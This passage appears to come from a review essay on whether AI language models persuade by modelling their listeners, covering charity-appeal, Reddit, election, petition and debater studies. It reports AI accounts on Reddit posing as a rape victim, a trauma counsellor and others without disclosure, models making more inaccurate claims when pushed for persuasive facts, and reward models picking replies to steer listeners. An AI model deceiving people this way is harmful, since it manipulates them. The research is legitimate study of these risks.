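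*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used the false-profile control with charity appeals. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote social media posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer charities. The researchers sorted American participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants each saw six posts, one generic, one correctly personalised and one falsely personalised from each kind of writer, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

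The false posts had been tailored to other people. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see what GPT-4.5 had written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. The correct and false appeals came from the same pool of posts, so a difference in writing quality can't explain why one kind did better.

Participants rated GPT-4.5's posts as less persuasive when the model had tailored them to a wrong profile, and a correct profile made almost no difference, roughly as in the calculation about the driving charge. In the second of two experiments, its generic posts scored 4.94 on a seven-point scale, its correctly personalised posts 4.93 and its falsely personalised posts 4.55. The first experiment had a similar pattern. Posts by human writers received about the same ratings whichever profile the writer had in mind, perhaps because the humans tailored less heavily than the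 model, so that a mismatch was harder to notice.

The donation results differed between the two experiments. In the first, with human and model posts pooled, correctly personalised appeals did not do significantly better than generic ones, and falsely personalised appeals did worst. In the second, people gave 13.7% of their bonus to correctly personalised appeals, 11.1% to generic ones and 11.0% to falsely personalised ones, so correct personalisation helped and false personalisation did about as well as none. For GPT-4.5's posts alone, the difference in donations between personalised and generic appeals was not significant in either experiment, although it came close in the second (*p* = 0.059). The researchers advise charities to use generic appeals unless they trust their data, which the ratings support better than the donations do.

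Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the new human writers wrote only for people like themselves. That can't explain any change in how well the model's posts did, because the researchers reused those posts from the first experiment. Any such change must come from the new participants, the human posts shown beside the model's, or chance. The stakes were also tiny, since the gap between 13.7% and 11.1% of ten cents is about a quarter of a cent and the researchers provided the money.

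The false profiles and the political experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts together show that what the model writes depends on the profile, and that readers can respond badly when the profile describes someone else. How badly they respond depends partly on the readers themselves. A message full of phrases meant for young, secular people will put off many older religious people, regardless of who or what wrote it and how little the writer understood.

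### Signals the listener did not choose to give

Models can also receive personal information during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot always opposed an opinion that the participant had chosen to defend. In half the conversations, the prompt included figures for how much these signals had varied during the participant's last turn, along with instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt the argument without mentioning the signals. In the other half, the prompt included neither the figures nor these instructions.

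Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot at 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one at 2.33. Across all conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when the chatbot was adaptive, or about 9.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with an interval from 1 to 18. The gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers revealed the sensing, but they always revealed it halfway through the session, so people may have just been getting used to the chatbot.

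An effect of 9.5 points would be far larger than anything demographic profiles have produced in big samples. But with 24 participants, the estimate is very uncertain, and nobody checked whether the model read people's emotions correctly. The adaptive chatbot also argued in a different style, with about 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary chatbot. It may have been more convincing because it made more assertions, and the instruction to infer a mood and choose a tone might have caused that regardless of the participant's heart rate. The researchers could have tested this by keeping the instructions the same and supplying another person's heart rate.

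A smaller test in the same paper does separate the signals from the instruction to use them. Four judges read 63 replies of each kind and decided whether the model had adapted to the person's emotion. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the prompt contained both the signals and the instruction, in 15.1% with the instruction alone, and in 2.8% with the signals alone. By this measure, the model rarely used the signals without the instruction. It may have been unable to interpret raw figures for pupil size, and a line about the listener's politics might well have more effect. Still, this is some evidence against the idea that the model looks for ways to influence its listener and uses whatever helps.

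### Does using a profile take a model of the listener?

A model's output depends on the words in its prompt, which is called conditioning. This is enough to explain why the output follows the profile, whether the profile is true or false. For example, adding "Republican, 58" to the prompt makes arguments that often appear near such descriptions more likely.

Conditioning on a profile and modelling the listener are not strict alternatives, because a listener model would also have to rely on the text in the prompt. The question is how the system gets from the profile to the argument. If "religious" simply makes words about faith and duty more likely, the system has at most the weakest kind of associative model. The results so far can be explained without a causal model of what this listener believes about the charity or the policy.

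In the donation study, GPT-4.5 wrote all its posts before the participants arrived. The survey software then looked up each person's group and displayed a post written for it. The system was therefore just a table with 24 entries when participants used it, but it could still produce a benefit from correct profiles and a penalty for false ones. Any modelling happened earlier, when GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, and was of types of people rather than individual participants.

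A conversation could reveal more about whether a model is modeling its listener, because the listener can contradict her profile. Suppose the prompt describes her as a Democrat, and she objects to a new tax because her shop barely survived the last one. If the model answers with a point about small shops, it might only be responding to her objection. A later argument about something she hasn't raised would be more informative if it fit a struggling shopkeeper and not a typical Democrat.

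In the debates that Salvi and colleagues have made public, participants often had to defend positions they rejected, so their arguments conflicted with their beliefs. GPT-4's prompt described them as impersonating a side. A persuader with a good model of its listener would treat her arguments as part of a role and use the profile to guess what she really thought. In some debates she would already agree with GPT-4, and the best strategy would be to strengthen her own view instead of rebutting arguments she didn't believe. The published analyses compare the debaters' style and persuasion strategies, but they don't test whether GPT-4 ever distinguished a participant's assigned position from her own view.

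## Field experiments on Reddit and studies around elections

Participants in the debate and charity experiments knew they were taking part in research, and the researchers chose the topic and paid them for their time. In a field experiment, people meet the persuader in ordinary life, and researchers measure something those people would do anyway. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025, without the knowledge of the people they were trying to persuade.

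*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) is a short draft reporting a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion that they are open to reconsidering, and others argue against it. If a reply convinces a poster to reconsider or modify her view, she publicly awards its author a "delta". The researchers, who asked not to be identified, used deltas as their outcome.

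### How the Reddit accounts worked

A filter first removed posts if answering them required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models' training data might not cover. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms, balancing the arms by topic and reading difficulty.

| Arm | How the models produced replies | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
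| Generic | From the post's title and text | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | From the post, plus the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-style | With a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | People's own direct replies to posts | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

For the personalised arm, another language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the five attributes. The researchers did not report how often it guessed correctly.

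The models drafted 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model then judged the replies in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes.

The system therefore generated alternative replies and kept one. If the judge chose the reply it predicted would persuade the poster, the researchers had built a system that steered, even though the models in it may not have planned anything. But the draft does not state the judge's criterion, and the judge could have picked the best-looking argument regardless of who would read it.

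### What the inferred traits added

Personalised replies earned deltas 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If the arms were equal in size, each had about 160 posts, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +9.5 points. The researchers would have needed around 16,000 posts in each arm to reliably detect a true gain of 1.2 points. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from personalisation, but like the larger laboratory studies, it gives no sign of a big one.

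The generic replies were also tailored in the broad sense, because a post on r/ChangeMyView sets out an opinion and usually the reasons for it, much as believers did in the conspiracy dialogues. Five guessed attributes apparently add little once the model has the person's own reasons. A hundred old comments could have revealed far more, such as which kinds of argument the poster had accepted before. The experiment tested only a very simple model of the listener, because the profiling model reduced those comments to a few labels.

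The community-style arm did about half as well as the other two, which is surprising for a model trained on successful comments. One possible reason is that it used only GPT-4o, while the other arms also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The forum's moderators objected that using several models made the findings hard to interpret. Their objection applies to this comparison, but not to the one between generic and personalised replies, which came from the same three models.

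### The human baseline

In the draft, the AI's success rate was three to six times the human rate. The researchers randomised posts between the three AI arms, but human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. Many may have written only a line or two, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 candidate replies. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised arm ranked in the 99th percentile of these users, and in the 98th percentile of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

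The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on, because they later disappeared from the forum. If people who delete their posts are less likely to award deltas, this exclusion inflated the AI's success rate. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even if none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been about 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline.

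Some of the posters may have been bots too, as readers commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) suggested, though without evidence. Random assignment should have spread any bots evenly across the three arms, so they would not bias the comparison between generic and personalised replies. But any deltas they awarded would not show that a person had changed their mind.

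Even a delta from a person can mark either a reversal or a small qualification. In an example from the draft, someone who wants higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects awards one for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which could be either. The researchers did not measure how far anyone's view moved or whether the change lasted, so a delta rate of 18% can't be converted into points on a rating scale. The forum also attracts people who have asked for counterarguments, unlike most voters.

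The AI accounts also used invented identities. The moderators' statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may treat such claims as evidence. Reddit comments often begin with the writer's relevant experience, so a model imitating them would also claim identities that suit the topic, even if it had not calculated that they would persuade. The draft does not compare comments with and without invented identities, so their share of the effect is unknown.

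### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users in late April. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission. The researchers apologised but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. According to the moderators, the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

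The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny. It also called the risks minimal and said it had no power to prevent publication. Retraction Watch reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers had abandoned the study. The results have therefore never gone through peer review.

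The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method avoids the ethical problem, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed her mind.

The draft also claims that users never suspected the accounts of using AI, and suggests that persuasive bots could blend seamlessly into online communities. But the moderators said in their statement that Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service, so some did attract attention.

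### Chatbots in three election campaigns

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied decisions that voters were about to make, using survey experiments held during real election campaigns and published in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

About two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the model was instructed to remain respectful and factual, and to tailor its arguments to each participant's stated political preferences. Because this instruction applied to every participant, one can't tell from the average effect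 how much the tailoring contributed.

The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports larger shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had effects of 10 points or more.

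These differences are probably due to how much people already knew. By late 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump as a politician for nine years, so the model could tell them little that was new. Many people in Massachusetts had probably thought much less about psychedelics.

Other results also suggest that the model persuades through information. Waldron reports that it became far less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts. They also coded the conversations for 27 rhetorical strategies, and supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Attempts to pre-empt objections were less common and less persuasive. This strategy comes closer to listener modelling than most, because the persuader has to guess what the voter would say next, although many objections are so familiar that a stock answer would do.

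In all three countries, the model also made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP in a report carried by Vanguard that the models were probably mirroring their training data, since right-leaning content online tends to be less accurate. If so, the model learned many of its false claims along with its arguments. That would fit fluent response better than a deliberate choice of the falsehoods most likely to persuade the listener.

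About a third of the American effect remained a month later, which would leave 1.3 of the 3.9 points among likely Trump voters. Rand also told AFP that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. He added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes."

### Changing a rating and producing an act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

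The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first, people also donated eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation. In a separate contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could raise more in charitable donations than professional canvassers. So these systems can move people to act, at least when the act is small and they are paid to have the conversation.

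Surprisingly, the most effective ways of changing opinions were not the most effective ways of getting signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but with so few conditions, a moderate relationship is still possible. By a rough calculation, the 95% intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79.

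The results for individual strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for a petition, but the worst way to get them to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 when the model helped people plan when and how they would act. People reported learning more from the more informative versions of the model, which also changed attitudes more but produced no more signatures.

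The explanation may be that the two effects occur in different people. Support rose mainly among people who had not supported the petition before, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Suppose the city's plan to charge drivers has its own petition. One resident's support rises from 35 to 50 after she learns about the free night hours, but she won't sign because she is still unsure about the plan. Another resident starts at 90 but has never got round to signing. When the model prompts her to take two minutes to do it now, she signs, and her rating stays at 90.

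This makes it important to specify which change a persuader is meant to produce. In the petition study, the models were instructed to get a signature. A system choosing its words for that purpose should stop arguing once a listener agrees and ask her to sign. If it keeps supplying facts, it may be following a familiar pattern of persuasive writing, or working towards a higher rating when the operator wanted a signature. A system trained on changes in ratings could also become very good at raising them without producing more of the acts they are meant to predict.

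One strategy gave the model descriptions of all the others and let it choose among them during the conversation. It raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, but its lead of 2.5 points over the best single strategy could easily be chance with about 1,000 people in each group. Afterwards, these participants reported nearly all the experiences that the separate strategies aimed to create, such as strong emotion or a sense of commitment. The average responses would be similar whether the model used a bit of everything on everyone or picked a different technique for each listener. Researchers could tell which it did by checking whether it gave facts to doubters and practical plans to people who already agreed.

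The petition study also affects how to interpret the election experiments. Explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies in those experiments, which measured preferences and intentions. A call to vote could get a supporter to the polling station even if it did little to change their opinion of the candidate.

### Influence outside the survey

By late 2026, most of the disagreement was about whether these effects would matter outside experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on the petition study, describes the real-world impact as uncertain. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. The saving is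 modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching voters, which a better argument does little to reduce. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, with or without AI.

American campaigns are nevertheless experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

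In a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026, only 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *دراسة أميركية*. Suppose all of them had talked to a chatbot built to persuade, and one in 25 had switched sides, as in the American experiment. Even if they had all switched in the same direction, this would be about 0.3% of adults. That could decide a very close race, but it is much smaller than a shift of several points in a survey might suggest.

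The same report describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users before the 2026 midterm elections, in which 36% asked a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. When users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The models tailored these recommendations to the user, and no campaign had told them whom to support. The researchers examined what people asked and how the models answered, so the study doesn't show whether any recommendation changed a vote.

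## Tailoring compared with the volume of information

The election experiments suggested that AI persuasion depends little on who the listener is. A language model can produce relevant facts faster than any human speaker, and people who haven't thought much about an issue may move towards the side that gives them more facts. If so, a model needs information about the subject but can give everyone much the same message.

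The best evidence for this explanation comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the listener. We can therefore compare, on the same scale, the effects of giving the model this information and of having it supply facts.

### Three ways to tell a model about its listener

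Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to add the listener's first rating and written explanation of it to the prompt. They also trained models on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further facts, including age, party, political knowledge and how important the issue was to the listener. Finally, they gave the same information to a separate model that chose between possible replies.

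The average gain of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) was in addition to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

The prompt-based method also comes close to a test that the conspiracy research lacked, because only some models received the listener's reasons in advance. Having them made very little difference. But listeners could still give their reasons to the other models during the conversation, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of receiving them a few turns earlier.

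Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain as evidence that people differ little in which messages persuade them. This is a reasonable inference if the models used the information well, but the gain would also be small if they used it badly, even if listeners differed a lot.

### Facts against strategies that depend on the listener

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. A basic prompt instructed the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while the information prompt instructed it to focus on facts and evidence. Two others depended much more on the listener. In deep canvassing, the model draws out the listener's views before arguing. In moral reframing, it connects its position to the listener's core moral values.

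The information prompt, which told the model to supply facts, produced a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, the prompts that most required the model to learn about its listener, were both significantly less persuasive than the basic prompt.

This counts against the idea that these models persuade by working out what a person thinks or values. It is weaker evidence that such knowledge couldn't help, because in a conversation of about seven turns, questions take up space the model could have used for arguments, and the model may also have used the answers poorly. Human canvassers have durably changed people's attitudes through long conversations, so the approach can work under other conditions.

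To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations, and its counts correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (*r* = 0.87). Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained.

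The researchers randomised the prompts, though, not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also make a model write longer replies or sound more confident, so adding one more fact to a conversation would not necessarily raise the listener's rating by 0.30 points.

### Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect

One part of these experiments was designed to steer the listener. The reward model mentioned at the start was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much the listener's belief had changed.

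At each turn, it read the conversation so far and chose from 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The persuading model itself didn't have to plan.

For two open Llama models, selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. For commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that the commercial models wrote more uniform candidates, which left the reward model with less to choose from.

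The number of claims does not seem to explain these gains. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, that is about 0.35 points, or 15% of the improvement. The same calculation for the commercial models in the last experiment gives 0.1 points of a 0.8-point gain. These estimates are rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts and because the first few claims in a conversation may have more effect than later ones. Still, the reward model was probably selecting for something besides the number of claims.

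The reward model could have been selecting better arguments, clearer writing, or replies that fitted what the listener had just said. It had access to the listener's messages, so it could have learned to score fitting replies higher. Researchers could test this by hiding those messages from the reward model. If most of the gain remained, the system would be steering an average listener, with very little adjustment to the particular one.

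The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this produced no significant gain (0.26 points). One possible reason is that the most persuasive conversations often involved listeners who were easy to persuade. A model that imitates these conversations learns what the persuader wrote, but it will talk to different listeners. The reward model could also learn from failures, because it had to predict small changes of mind as well as large ones.

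### More claims, and more false ones

Another model fact-checked all the claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. The information prompt made some of the most persuasive models much less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in the last experiment, the figures were 72% and 82%. Selection by the reward model also lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points.

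Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Their estimate was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in an average condition.

The false claims don't appear to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, less persuasive (by 0.73 points, *p* = 0.157). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

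The simplest explanation is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of ones it knows well and starts making mistakes. A persuader that invented facts to suit its listener would presumably benefit from them. Listeners also didn't notice the mistakes much. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to the listener's feeling that her partner had "lied or made things up" (*r* = 0.05).

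### Expert humans, and an AI slowed to their pace

Until 2025, the evidence didn't show that models were more persuasive than humans. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which covered work up to May 2025, found an average difference of *g* = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied far more than chance would explain.

Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A model can supply little more information than a person in that space, so the small difference fits the volume explanation. Many of the studies also used models as old as GPT-3. A combined analysis found that models did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. But it fitted five coefficients to 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, so it deserves little weight.

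In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues let elite debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered them bonuses. The AI persuaders, which followed the information prompt, still beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second.

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the one-point improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

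The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to about 55 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners rated its arguments 11.8 points weaker and said they had learned 11.8 points less, but they felt only 6.8 points less understood.

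Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The figure was about the same among humans alone, although there were only four human groups. Humans who relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

This is strong evidence that high output gives AI an advantage, because the slower AI argued for the same positions with the same kind of listeners. But the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. And an R² of 0.89 describes group averages, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of the variation in whether individual listeners change their minds.

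The debaters' figures suggest that persuasiveness doesn't depend only on the number of claims. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The coached debaters were therefore as persuasive as the slower AI with fewer than half as many claims. In an analysis of all the conversations that adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Excluding the slower AI changed the estimate to −0.9, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

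If the debaters did persuade more with each claim, the experiment did not test why. They may have been better at choosing claims for the person they were talking to, chosen evidence that would be stronger for any listener, or sounded more trustworthy.

### Donations, and what remained months later

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's advantage extended to persuading people to give money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

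Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. In the petition experiments, facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures, so the kind of information probably matters a lot. A listener who already cares about children in poverty may need to know what her 50 pence will buy. The published analysis doesn't relate the number of claims to donations, so it is unclear whether the AI's advantage here came from the volume of information.

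Listeners rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire. The largest differences were in helping them plan to give (15.0 points) and building up their commitment (12.6). The difference was smaller for the one technique in Claude's instructions (10.3). Claude may have gone beyond its instructions and used whatever seemed likely to work, but the researchers point out that people who feel convinced may rate everything about a conversation more highly.

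The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. When the researchers offered donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on what the donors gave.

The conspiracy dialogues had more lasting effects, at least in the original experiment, where belief had not significantly recovered after two months. Rebutting someone's own reasons may have a longer-lasting effect than presenting a large number of facts, but the comparison can't establish this, because the follow-up came much sooner and people keep hearing new arguments about government policy but may not about the moon landing.

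### How volume can replace a listener model

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A large number of claims may make the case look strong, whatever the claims are. Or more claims may be more likely to include the argument the listener is most open to. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

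The last possibility matters most for the question of listener modelling. The woman whose mother works nights, for example, has one doubt about the driving charge, and only certain facts address it. Suppose a model knows nothing about her and each claim it makes has a 5% chance of being one of those facts. The chance that at least one of *n* claims answers her doubt is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. A persuader that understood her somewhat better might double the chance for each claim to 10%.

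| Claims in the conversation | At least one answers her doubt (5% each) | At least one answers her doubt (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 46% | 72% |
| 37 | 85% | 98% |

With 37 claims, a persuader that has no information about the woman addresses her doubt 85% of the time. To do as well with only 12 claims, a persuader would have to be three times as good at choosing them, so that each had a nearly 15% chance of addressing her doubt. Making more claims can therefore substitute for having a model of the listener. The woman may read the fact about free night hours and feel that the model understood her situation, when that fact was just one of many it gave about the charge.

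The calculation assumes that claims are independent and that irrelevant ones do no harm. But a model often makes several claims about the same point, which lowers the chance of addressing a different doubt. The 5% is also invented. A chance of about 9% would reproduce the ratio between the effects of the slower and the full-speed AI, roughly 9.7 and 13.9 points, but this match doesn't test the calculation, because the 9% was chosen to produce it.

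A listener model should therefore help most when the persuader has to be brief. In the table, doubling the quality of each choice adds 26 percentage points with 12 claims and only 13 with 37. Researchers could test this by giving the slower AI the listener's reasons in half of its conversations. If personalisation still added less than a point, the volume of claims could not explain why its effect was so small.

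In the 2025 results, an average conversation had only 5.6 claims, so there was plenty of room to choose better ones. If personal information had doubled the chance that each claim answered the listener's doubt, the chance that at least one did would have risen from 25% to 45%. The actual persuasive effect rose by about 5% in relative terms. This suggests that either the personal information added little to what the models learned from the conversation, or listeners' doubts are too similar for it to matter.

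The claims that don't answer her doubt also help show whether the model is tailoring its argument. A persuader that knew what worried the woman could leave out traffic flow and noise and focus on night shifts, while one that relies on volume would include all three. We can't distinguish the two by counting claims, but we could by analyzing which claims the model leaves out for which listeners.

### Listeners who argue back less

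Some of the AI's success may depend on how listeners behave towards a machine. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. A language model wrote the replies to both groups and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

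People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Pilot studies suggested that people saw little point in arguing with an AI because they considered it harder to persuade than a person, often because they believed it had no real opinions or had fixed ones.

Since a language model wrote the replies in both groups, a better model of the listener can't explain the difference. The effect may not be general, however, because exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in the conspiracy dialogues when they presented the AI as a human expert.

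In the contest with expert humans, the researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was an AI, but many could probably guess when a 300-word reply arrived instantly. Listeners rated the slower AI as 7.5 points more humanlike. They may have been more willing to argue with a partner that seemed human, which could explain some of the slower AI's lost persuasiveness, rather than the missing claims.

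Long, fast messages may also leave people less chance to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility and note that opinions formed with less thought usually fade faster. They didn't find that the AI's effect faded faster than the humans'. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out that the AI's effect faded faster.

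### "No personalisation" still allows tailoring

A model with no profile of the listener could still answer what the listener wrote, as with the generic replies on Reddit. The comparison therefore measured what advance information added to a conversation that was already tailored, so the small benefit of personalisation is not evidence that tailoring adds little.

The count of claims has the same problem. A claim about charging hours counts once whether the model chose it for the woman whose mother works nights or gave it to everybody. So the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion does not show that the claims were generic. Some of the conversations with the most information may also have contained the most direct answers to what listeners said.

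The earlier comparison with static messages comes closer to removing tailoring. Conversation added 2.9 points over a static message for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. At 0.30 points per claim, these gains would require 10 to 12 additional claims. The average conversation in the experiments had fewer than six claims, and the static messages presumably contained some too.

These two models may have made more claims than average, but the number of claims probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The rest could come from replying to the listener, but it could also be because people in a conversation spent longer on the issue, wrote out their own thoughts, and may have paid more attention than people who only had to read.

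The experiment suggested for the conspiracy dialogues, in which some people receive replies written for somebody else, could also hold the volume of information constant. Researchers could pair two people who discuss the same issue and have similar starting ratings but different reasons for them. The first would have an ordinary conversation. The second would receive the claims from that conversation in the same order, with each reply reworded just enough to acknowledge what she had said. Both would get the same number of claims at the same speed, so any difference in persuasion would come from choosing the claims for the listener.

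Neither set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included such a group. The closest comparisons are the charity appeals written for false profiles and the fixed lists of facts about the Trump and Kirk shootings, neither of which involved a conversation.

If the second person's rating rose as much as the first's, the volume of information would be almost enough to explain the persuasion. If it rose by two or three points less, choosing claims for the listener would matter, even though knowing the listener's age and party hardly does. As in the conspiracy dialogues, the language model could still choose those claims without a model of the listener's beliefs, because the first person had typed her reasons into the conversation.

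## Whether models find out what a listener knows and wants

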